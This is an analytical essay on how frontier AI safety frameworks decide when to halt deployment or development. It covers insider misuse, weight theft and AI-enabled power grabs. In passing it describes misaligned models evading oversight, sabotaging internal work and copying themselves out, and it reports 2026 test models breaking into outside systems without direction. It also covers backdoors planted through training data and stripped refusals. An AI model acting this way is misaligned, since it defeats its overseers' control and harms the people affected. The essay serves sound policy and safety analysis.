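# Where the split between misuse and misalignment breaks down in AI halt provisions

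## How safety frameworks match two kinds of halt to two kinds of risk

Several of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, publish safety frameworks. These documents set out which dangers a company tests its models for, what protections it will put in place, and when it will hold back. Three of the best known are the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google, which makes Gemini; the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

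Most of a safety framework covers precautions that a company takes while it keeps working. A smaller part covers halt provisions, which are clauses that state when the developer will stop or delay an activity until its safeguards are adequate. The activity might be selling access to a model, using it inside the company, or training it further. Developers often decide which of these to stop based on the kind of harm the model might do.

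Safety frameworks deal mainly with two kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to cause severe harm, for example by getting its help with a biological weapon. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims, or takes actions, that its developer did not intend and would not allow. When OpenAI chooses safeguards, it plans separately for a malicious user who uses the model to do harm and for a misaligned model that does harm on its own. OpenAI calls harm "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

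No developer wants to wait for harm on that scale before acting, so the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

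Three stages in a model's life matter for halts. First, the developer trains and tests the model. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use it for practical work such as writing code. In external deployment, the model is available to people outside the company, from a few testers to the general public. During testing, OpenAI runs a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, to find out how much help an attacker could get. Such a reduced-refusal model, whose trained refusals the developer has weakened or removed, runs before release and may be the most dangerous form of the model that ever runs.

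A deployment halt prevents or ends the use of a model, but its development may continue. A development halt stops training, testing or other work on the model inside the company. Stopping internal use is formally a deployment halt, but it comes close to a development halt in a company whose researchers use the model in their work every day.

A development halt hurts a company much more than a deployment halt. A company that halts deployment loses sales but keeps learning, while one that halts development falls behind its rivals. Anthropic argues that a development halt can also make the world less safe, because if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This creates an incentive to find a rule that keeps development halts rare by reserving them for dangers that no less drastic measure would reduce.

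### The argument for the split

The usual rule for matching kinds of halt to kinds of risk relies on four premises, or something like them, though no company lays them out in this form.

1. Misuse needs a hostile person who has access to the model.
2. People gain access only through external release.
3. A misaligned model is dangerous wherever it runs, so releasing it adds little to the danger.
4. Each dangerous capability belongs to one kind of risk.

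If premises 1 and 2 are true, nobody can misuse a model that stays inside the company. A deployment halt then removes misuse risk entirely, and adding a development halt would be a large burden with no further reduction in that risk. Under premise 3, withholding release leaves most of the misalignment risk in place, because the model already runs on the company's computers and may already write its code. The halt therefore has to cover work inside the company. Premise 4 makes this scheme practical because it lets a developer assign each threshold to one category in advance, with biology under misuse and AI research under misalignment, and look up the right halt when a test comes back positive.

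The result is a category-based rule, which picks the halt by the kind of risk. It requires developers to halt deployment for misuse risk and to halt or limit development and internal use for misalignment risk.

Parts of this reasoning appear in the companies' own explanations. In May 2025, Anthropic justified leaving sophisticated insiders out of the security standard it then applied by saying that the biological and chemical threat it had in mind involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) would bring this about more readily than theft would. For its threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic was instead worried about AI systems committing sabotage within the company. Google explains briefly in a footnote that it treats the two categories differently because different deployments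 could lead to severe harm in each.

Some of the premises are stronger than others. Premise 1 is close to a definition of misuse, and counterexamples are hard to find. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how well companies control access. Premise 3 combines two claims, and the claim about release doesn't follow from the claim about danger, because a model can be dangerous before release and more dangerous after it. Premise 4 requires the relevant skills to be useful either to human attackers or to misaligned models but never to both, which is unlikely for a general-purpose technology.

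Hard cases put pressure on different premises:

- An insider is an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to a developer's models or systems. An insider can misuse a model that nobody has released, which tests premise 2.
- A thief who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. That also tests premise 2.
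- Wide release of a misaligned model tests premise 3, since it multiplies the copies at work and the systems they can touch.
- Skill at breaking into computers tests premise 4. A criminal has a use for it, and so does a model that is getting around its developer's controls.
- In 2026, models under test broke into outside systems before any release and without a hostile person directing them to. These incidents support the first half of premise 3 (the danger was there during testing) while putting further strain on premise 4.

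None of the three frameworks adopts the category-based rule whole. Each breaks with it at a different point.

### Google's acceptance rules

Google's safety framework comes closest to matching two kinds of halt to two kinds of risk. It sets out when Google will accept a model's risk "for further development or deployment". A model passes if it has reached no threshold; otherwise it must meet requirements for deployment and security mitigations. Deployment mitigations counter harmful behaviour while people use the model, and include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does and checking who its users are. Security mitigations keep unauthorized people from copying or altering the weights.

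When Google requires deployment mitigations depends on the type of risk. For its misuse thresholds, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, it requires adequate deployment mitigations only before external deployment and expressly exempts internal deployment and further development. For its thresholds on machine-learning research and misalignment, it requires these mitigations before both external deployment and high-risk internal deployment.

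High-risk internal deployment means use of a model by Google's own employees for work that could enable a severe threat scenario. Google's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. Security work could let a model weaken the defences meant to contain it, and automating research could let it shape its successors. Using the same model to edit a slide deck presumably falls outside the definition.

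The misalignment threshold is at the lower, "tracked" level. A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The model can still pass if Google shows that mitigations reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it a material danger. The second route allows a model to pass without extra deployment mitigations even if it is able to undermine control.

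The category-based rule fits fairly well so far, since misuse triggers conditions on release and misalignment triggers conditions on some internal work as well. It doesn't fit further development, for which Google does not require deployment mitigations in either category. Google's highest research threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Under the acceptance rules, Google could keep training that model before its deployment mitigations were adequate. The company describes applying safety measures throughout a model's life, including during training, but acceptance for further development doesn't depend on them.

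Google's framework recommends security levels for model weights in both categories of risk. It uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, with five security levels (SL) ordered by the strength of the attacker each should stop. Google recommends "2+", an enhanced version of level 2, for its critical misuse thresholds, level 3 for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for a model that automates a research team. It can accept less if, for example, its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

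The closest thing to a development halt in Google's text is a security requirement. It is meant mostly to stop people from stealing models, though Google notes that the same measures guard against a model copying itself to outside systems. The text does not make misalignment a reason to stop training.

Google's wording is also hard to reconcile with two of the premises. When Google assesses misalignment risk, it considers the scope of deployment because a small private deployment may pose substantially less risk than a large public one. Scope would hardly matter if release added little to the danger of a misaligned model. As for premise 4, Google describes its machine-learning research thresholds as levels at which misalignment, misuse and "structural" risks may all become severe. The safeguards it lists for them include measures against large-scale misuse as well as limits on a model's affordances,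 meaning what the model can reach and do where it runs. The non-misuse half of the framework therefore also covers a good deal of misuse.

The definition of high-risk internal deployment depends on what employees use the model for, which hints at a different approach. A rule built entirely on that principle would be context-based, and would set the type of halt according to who can access the model and what the model can access.

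### OpenAI's tiers of severity

OpenAI divides risks first by severity. Version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards before deployment for models at High. For models at Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them.

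The guidelines for each area at High look like this:

| Area in which the model is at High | Before external deployment | For internal deployment | Security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse | None listed | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment, if the use is large-scale | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | None listed | None listed | Yes |

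Biology follows the category-based rule exactly. OpenAI applies both treatments to cybersecurity, so it doesn't accept that every capability belongs to a single kind of risk. Of the three areas, self-improvement has the most to do with humans losing control of an AI system, so the category-based rule would restrict internal use first, but OpenAI lists only security controls. It explains that this threshold is an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments in safety and security that the Critical threshold will require.

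The commentator ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read the guidelines the same way but qualified the point about misalignment safeguards for cybersecurity with "probably". The hedge is fair, because the framework's general text is broader than the guidelines. It requires safeguards before deployment for any model at High, and it covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model at High or above, as part of its research into models that can carry out long tasks without human direction.

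At the Critical level, OpenAI's response no longer depends on the kind of risk. In all three areas, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In biology, for example, a model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. The harm there comes from a person with a weapon, so on premises 1 and 2 keeping the model away from the public would be enough. OpenAI would still stop the training. The reason seems to be that it doesn't trust premise 2 at this level, since it wants its approach to Critical capabilities to hold up against malicious actors "either internal or external" as well as against misalignment.

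As written, this halt lasts until OpenAI has specified a standard, which it writes itself. A separate provision requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, and writing down a standard would not by itself satisfy it, so calling the clause a placeholder would be a bit harsh. But version 2 contains no Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

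OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

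A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mixes the two approaches differently. It exists to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and its bar for harm is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It applies one test of acceptable risk to four kinds of danger, including loss of control. A model that passes may be developed further, used internally and deployed, whatever the kind of danger. The framework does separate the risks in its scope, however. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models getting around oversight.

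### Anthropic's dependence on competitors

Anthropic's policy takes into account what other developers are doing, which the category-based rule leaves out. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The misalignment threshold depends partly on use, since it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone.

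The commitments to delay are in an appendix and apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress speeds up to roughly twice its usual rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

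Two situations then bind the company to delay:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk.

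If a competitor has adopted a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

In both cases where Anthropic's commitment is binding, it covers development and deployment together. The argument that risk is contained has to address outside users, weight thieves, malicious employees and the model's own behaviour, and a failure on any of these could delay both development and deployment. This is stricter than the category-based rule, which would let development continue if misuse were the only problem. But Anthropic's commitment is also much narrower, because it requires no delay to development or deployment for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research.

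Neither commitment applies if a competitor with weak safety measures is close behind, because Anthropic is then not safely in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic gives this scenario as its reason for rewriting the policy, and wrote that it had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but this leaves the decision open. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Earlier versions of the policy were more demanding. Anthropic's summary of its October 2024 revision refers to a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

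### Revisions during 2026

All three frameworks are still changing. In version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, Google merged a separate, exploratory misalignment domain into its domain for machine-learning research, among other changes. Anthropic's version 3.4 was its fifth of the year. OpenAI's framework is the oldest, and the company has said it is replacing it.

The pressure to revise OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came from its Critical tier. On August 10, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI described tighter safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that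 the company was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dated from 2023.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review between research, internal deployment and external deployment. A later OpenAI system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still grades models as High or Critical. That suggests the two tiers remain in force, although a rewritten framework could keep the same labels.

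The September document gives some idea of where the rewrite might go. In it, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The proposal has no exemption for models whose only known danger is misuse. If OpenAI makes it binding, a missing safety argument could stop training whether the risk was misuse or misalignment, and the company would be further from the category-based rule than it was in 2025.

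## Misuse by insiders of models that were never released

Premise 2 of the usual argument holds that people gain access to a model only through external release. Taken literally, this is false at every AI company, because people must train and test a model before its release, and companies often use it internally well before they sell it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on internal deployment from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

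A more charitable reading is that insiders do have access, but are so few and so well controlled that the danger from them is negligible compared with that from the public. That may well be true of some insiders, depending largely on what they want to do and how many other people's help they would need.

### What insiders can reach

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three differences between internal and external use: companies configure the model differently, staff have privileged access to it, and staff use it for higher-stakes work. The first two differences matter most for misuse.

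Employees can often use models that their company hasn't released, and some can use models that refuse fewer requests. Stix and colleagues describe an extreme type, the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Companies keep such models from the public to prevent misuse, but their researchers routinely experiment with them. If an internal tool runs on one of these models, anyone who uses the tool may get help that the released model would refuse to give.

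Some employees may also be able to change how a model behaves. An employee who can freely write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, could tell the model always to act in the employee's own interest. Employees may also be able to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. Stix and colleagues report that some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune models themselves, and that the resulting versions can be hard to track.

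Safeguards on internal use also tend to be looser. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it still required any system open to the general public to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards. For internal use, it instead required access controls and monitoring. The quality of monitoring at any company is hard to know. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to reach a state of "eyes on everything", with central logs of all critical AI development work, which suggests that the logs were still incomplete when the company wrote the policy.

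AI companies also give their researchers large clusters of chips for training and running models, so an insider could set many copies of a model to work on one problem. A customer who tried this would have to pay for the computing power, and the company would probably ask what it was for.

A single employee may not have all of this. A company might open a new model to everyone, to selected teams, or only to its leadership. Stix and colleagues call their account speculative because companies publish so little about internal use, but they give two reasons to expect weaker protection inside companies. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which creates pressure to loosen them for staff. Protecting customers also protects a company's sales and reputation, and this incentive is weaker for internal tools.

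### Lone employees, state agents and executives

The simplest case is an employee with no backing who wants to build a weapon or launch a cyberattack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article from July 2026, describes an insider who strips a model's safety filters and gets it to orchestrate a massive attack. An insider with a reduced-refusal model wouldn't even need to strip the filters. Such an employee doesn't have to find a jailbreak, as an outside attacker would. The main obstacles are logs, colleagues and practical steps such as obtaining materials for a weapon.

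Lone employees could also tamper with the next model. Stix and colleagues mention someone who subtly alters training data or tests to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off. If the backdoor persisted across generations, the company would keep producing models loyal to that employee. This is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment, because a person misuses a position of trust and the result is a model with aims its developer did not intend.

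A staff member who acts for a state might do any of these things, or copy the model weights, which would be theft. A background check can miss such a person because it covers only the past, and an intelligence service can recruit or coerce an employee years later. It will choose one with useful access. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, it also excluded insiders compromised by a state.

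Executives are the third case. They may want political power more than a weapon, and they have authority over the people and systems meant to restrain everyone else.

### What Google and Anthropic say about insiders

Google covers insider misuse in one short paragraph. It says that it monitors for future risks, but that baseline controls "such as background checks and access restrictions" effectively address insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds, so it requires no additional mitigations. This helps explain why its misuse rules exempt internal deployment.

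Google describes misuse risk as the risk of threat actors using "deployed or exfiltrated" models, where "exfiltrated" means copied out of the company. This definition doesn't clearly cover an employee who uses the company's own computers to misuse a model that is still in testing.

Google's recommended security for critical misuse thresholds includes measures against insiders, such as insider-risk teams and reviews of training data for tampering. These measures are mainly meant to stop people from taking or altering the weights. Some would probably deter other misuse too, but an employee doesn't need to take or alter the weights to ask a dangerous question through a tool he is allowed to use.

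*DeepMind's “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) criticised the first version of the framework, written by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, for not specifying whether "deployment" included internal use. A DeepMind researcher replied that it meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, that one of the document's levels of mitigation did discuss internal deployment, and that Google already had an insider-threat programme. In the exchange that followed, Stein-Perlman took the passage on internal access to be about misuse. The 2024 framework did not tie its mitigations to particular thresholds, so it did not require limits on internal access. It did include them as a possible response to a dangerous model, whereas in 2026 Google counts them as part of a baseline that is already sufficient, though the change may be partly one of labelling.

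Anthropic asks for far more, but only at its threshold for automated research. At that point, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not significantly enable even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" to cause catastrophic harm. These insiders include the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. The argument must account for internal tools that are less restricted than the developer's products, and for insiders who modify the model. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, and controls or monitoring strong enough to stop employees and contractors from getting around it.

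Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry, but its own plan is more modest. The company will use AI to search its development logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

Anthropic's recommendation about insiders takes effect late, only once AI could replace the company's whole research staff or has dramatically sped up progress. Two other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree, and Anthropic already has protections in place for it. The second covers models that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. For both, the recommended argument covers harm through the company's products and through stolen weights but does not mention employees who use internal tools. Nobody can say how much time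 will separate the three thresholds, and they could be reached in any order. But a model could plausibly give a rogue employee expert help with a pathogen long before it could run a research company. Anthropic acknowledges that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding versions of the same protections.

The two companies disagree less than it first appears, because Google is talking about today's misuse thresholds and Anthropic about a later stage of AI. If a model helps with weapons but can't yet automate research, neither framework requires special protection against an employee who misuses it without taking it out of the company.

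Outsiders have little means of checking whether ordinary controls are good enough. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system. Of three state AI safety laws, only California's SB 53 was in effect in July 2026. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that nothing in the state laws requires companies' safety practices to meet a minimum standard. The largest developers regularly file private reports on internal use with a California state office, where a single adviser reviews them. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own plans, but it will not require them to assess whether those plans are adequate.

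### Comparing insiders with the public

Anthropic left insiders out of its security standard partly because it judged that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the level of risk. The same reasoning could apply to employees who misuse a model without stealing it.

Suppose a released model has 100 million users, one in a million of them is hostile, and safeguards fail against 1% of hostile users. Suppose also that 2,000 company insiders can use a version with no safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people, times the share who are hostile, times the chance that safeguards fail.

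| Group (all figures invented) | People | Share who are hostile | Chance that safeguards fail | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Insiders, higher estimate | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2 |
| Insiders, lower estimate | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

Insiders are twice as dangerous as the entire public under the higher estimate and a fiftieth as dangerous under the lower one. The two rows differ only in the assumed share of hostile insiders, so whether insiders are more dangerous than the public depends on that assumption.

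The two groups are equally dangerous when one insider in 2,000 is hostile, which is 500 times the rate among the public. There are 50,000 times as many users as insiders, but safeguards stop 99 out of 100 hostile users, so the factor is 50,000 divided by 100, or 500.

The estimate of one in 100,000 would mean about one hostile insider across fifty companies of this size, while one in 1,000 would mean two in every company. For employees who privately want to kill thousands of people, something close to the lower figure seems much more likely, and vetting should reduce it further. A rate taken from the general population doesn't apply to state agents, because a foreign service can deliberately recruit one of the 2,000 employees, and one recruit in the right job may be enough.

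Better safeguards on the public version increase insiders' share of the risk. If safeguards fail against only one hostile user in a thousand, the public's expected successes fall to 0.1, and insiders match that if one in 20,000 is hostile. Internal controls reduce insiders' share. If logging and access limits stopped nine in ten hostile insiders, the higher estimate for insiders would fall from 2 to 0.2. Google's confidence in baseline controls presumably rests on a similar judgement, but its framework gives no figures.

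A deployment halt eliminates the public's contribution but leaves the insiders' unchanged. On the lower estimate, it removes 98% of the total expected successes, so premise 2 is false but the error makes little difference. On the higher estimate, it removes only a third.

The calculation also treats every success as equally bad and every attacker as acting alone. This simplification is reasonable for a lone employee with a weapon but poor for executives, because their position matters more than how many of them there are.

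### Seizing power with few people

The objection that staff are few and vetted has an obvious appeal, and for lone attackers it is probably right. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the case that small numbers would be no comfort if the aim were to take over a country. It was published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

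1. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse, and their refusal has been an important check on leaders.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those people and follow the orders of one person.
3. Access to the most capable systems may narrow to a handful of executives or officials. Companies will restrict dangerous capabilities, and once AI can do AI research, human researchers will no longer need access for their jobs.
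4. A person with exclusive access could use it to hack automated military systems, develop weapons in secret, or build AI systems with hidden loyalties that later reach the armed forces.

The third step is the most relevant to halt provisions. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on the grounds of productivity or legal liability, and employees would find this hard to prevent. Forethought adds that senior figures can direct computing power to their own projects. Stix and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new model. Misuse could then develop from a series of apparently harmless uses, without any initial plot. Ordinary corporate abuse usually needs human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but an AI system could eliminate both.

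This answers the argument from small numbers only under a strong assumption about AI capability. Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and it accepts that the systems of 2025 were too limited to help much with a coup. Some of its scenarios also require armies to have handed a good deal of force to autonomous machines. None of this refutes Google's claim about its current misuse thresholds, which have no separate category for seizing power.

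Anthropic's choice of threshold is easier to understand given that, once a model can replace the entire research staff, insiders no longer need the colleagues who might have objected or informed the press. Strict controls on insiders make sense at that point, and they need to cover the chief executive. But the threshold comes too late to guard against a lone employee with access to a reduced-refusal model.

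Baseline controls also work badly against executives. A background check on a chief executive is little help in predicting what he will do with a technology that didn't exist when the board hired him. Access restrictions can even make things worse, because although limiting a model to a small leadership group means fewer people could misuse it, it also leaves fewer people to notice misuse.

A deployment halt has the same drawback on a larger scale. Forethought argues that if everyone had access to the capabilities useful for a coup, different groups could keep each other in check, and that the danger is greatest when a single actor has them. It recommends sharing strategic planning ability widely but showing more dangerous capabilities only to trusted outsiders such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of several branches of government. For this one kind of misuse,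 a halt that shuts out the public and these overseers while the leadership keeps using the model could increase the risk it is supposed to remove.

A development halt would prevent a stronger model, which could matter a great deal, but the existing one would still be on the company's computers. Forethought mostly proposes controls on use. Companies could log all use of models that have no guardrails, require several people to approve access, and divide the development process among separate teams. They could also avoid training such models, although OpenAI, for one, relies on something close to one in its tests. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on need, overseen by two internal bodies.

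An executive determined to seize power might remove these controls. Forethought concedes this and offers two main answers. First, some protections, such as terms in government contracts, are hard for one party to cancel. Second, many people who would take power if given an easy opportunity may never seek one out, so safeguards that prevent easy opportunities could stop most attempts. The second answer relies on a plausible guess about motives.

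The same difficulty affects halt provisions. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment may go ahead. They must share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. These are useful checks, but if the chief executive is the one misusing the model, he or she would still normally be one of the two people deciding whether to halt.

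## Theft of model weights before release

An insider who misuses a model through the company's own tools does so on computers the company can monitor. If an insider or an outside hacker steals the weights and runs them elsewhere, the company cannot see what the thief does with them. Both can do this before the model is released, so theft is a second way for premise 2 to fail.

### What a thief gets

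Most of the protection on a commercial AI service is separate from the model itself. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections for Claude Opus 4. Classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor requests and answers, block material that could help with biological weapons. Other systems review conversations afterwards, and staff patch jailbreaks as they find them. All of this runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so it doesn't affect a thief who runs the weights on his own machines.

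Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so a thief gets the refusals too, but they don't hold up well. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do this when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, because they could just try again a few times.

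Stealing a model also saves nearly all of the cost of making one. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Apart from the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

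Model weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. RAND considers five settings where a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal deployment, the public service, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. The first three can come before release.

RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The public record probably understates the number of thefts and leaks, because most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

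### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" and defined a security level to match each. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of the matching class and every class below it.

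| Level | Most capable attackers it should stop | Where the frameworks recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Google, as "2+": weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Google: substantially accelerated AI progress |
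| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Google: automation of a research team. Anthropic, roughly: novel chemical or biological weapons, automated research |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | – |

For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic names no RAND level and recommends precautions against "opportunistic" theft.

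SL3 is the first level that defends against insiders, who RAND warns are one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. To reach SL3, a company has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and let the rest use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Google's "2+" adds some protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, so it falls between SL2 and SL3.

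SL4 is a much bigger step, because the attackers it should stop can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. Anthropic used to present this level as something it would reach on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that since February 2026 it has been only an industry-wide recommendation, although Anthropic kept the protections it already had. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, claims SL5 is not currently possible. Work on SL5 has started, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements.

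### Google's reasons for asking for less

Google gives a separate reason for stopping at "2+" at each of its misuse thresholds.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are so hard to defend against. But the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources, and Google doubts that they could carry out a theft as well as a crime syndicate. This reasoning assumes that the thief and the user are the same person, so it fails if a more capable group steals the weights and then sells or publishes them.

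Google can't make the same argument about cyber attacks, because it says that well-resourced states might well want a model that greatly assists hacking. Instead, it justifies stopping at "2+" by arguing that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

This reply has some merit, since software companies can use AI to find and fix the same flaws that an attacker would exploit. But defenders can adapt to a theft only if someone notices it, and a state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Defenders also need a comparable model. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If the weights are stolen before release, attackers get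 the model first, unless the developer has already given trusted defenders early access.

Google recommends stronger security for models that can do AI research because a thief could use them to build better models. It asks for no more than SL3 when a model only speeds up research, because it expects the speedup to come from building many models into a company's working methods, and a thief would have only the weights. It asks for more once a model can automate a whole research team, since a thief with enough computing power might then quickly reach capabilities far beyond those at the other thresholds.

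These levels are all minimums for the industry, and Google says its own security may often exceed them. It also thinks they will do little good unless every frontier developer adopts them. Even so, a level that isn't designed to stop a state's targeted operation is an odd choice for a capability that Google expects states to want.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in what it described as a minor revision to a footnote. The revision extended an exclusion for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

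Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has neither. The definition depends only on access, so an employee with the right permissions counts as sophisticated regardless of technical skill. The standard therefore covers basic insiders but excludes sophisticated ones, who would find theft easiest.

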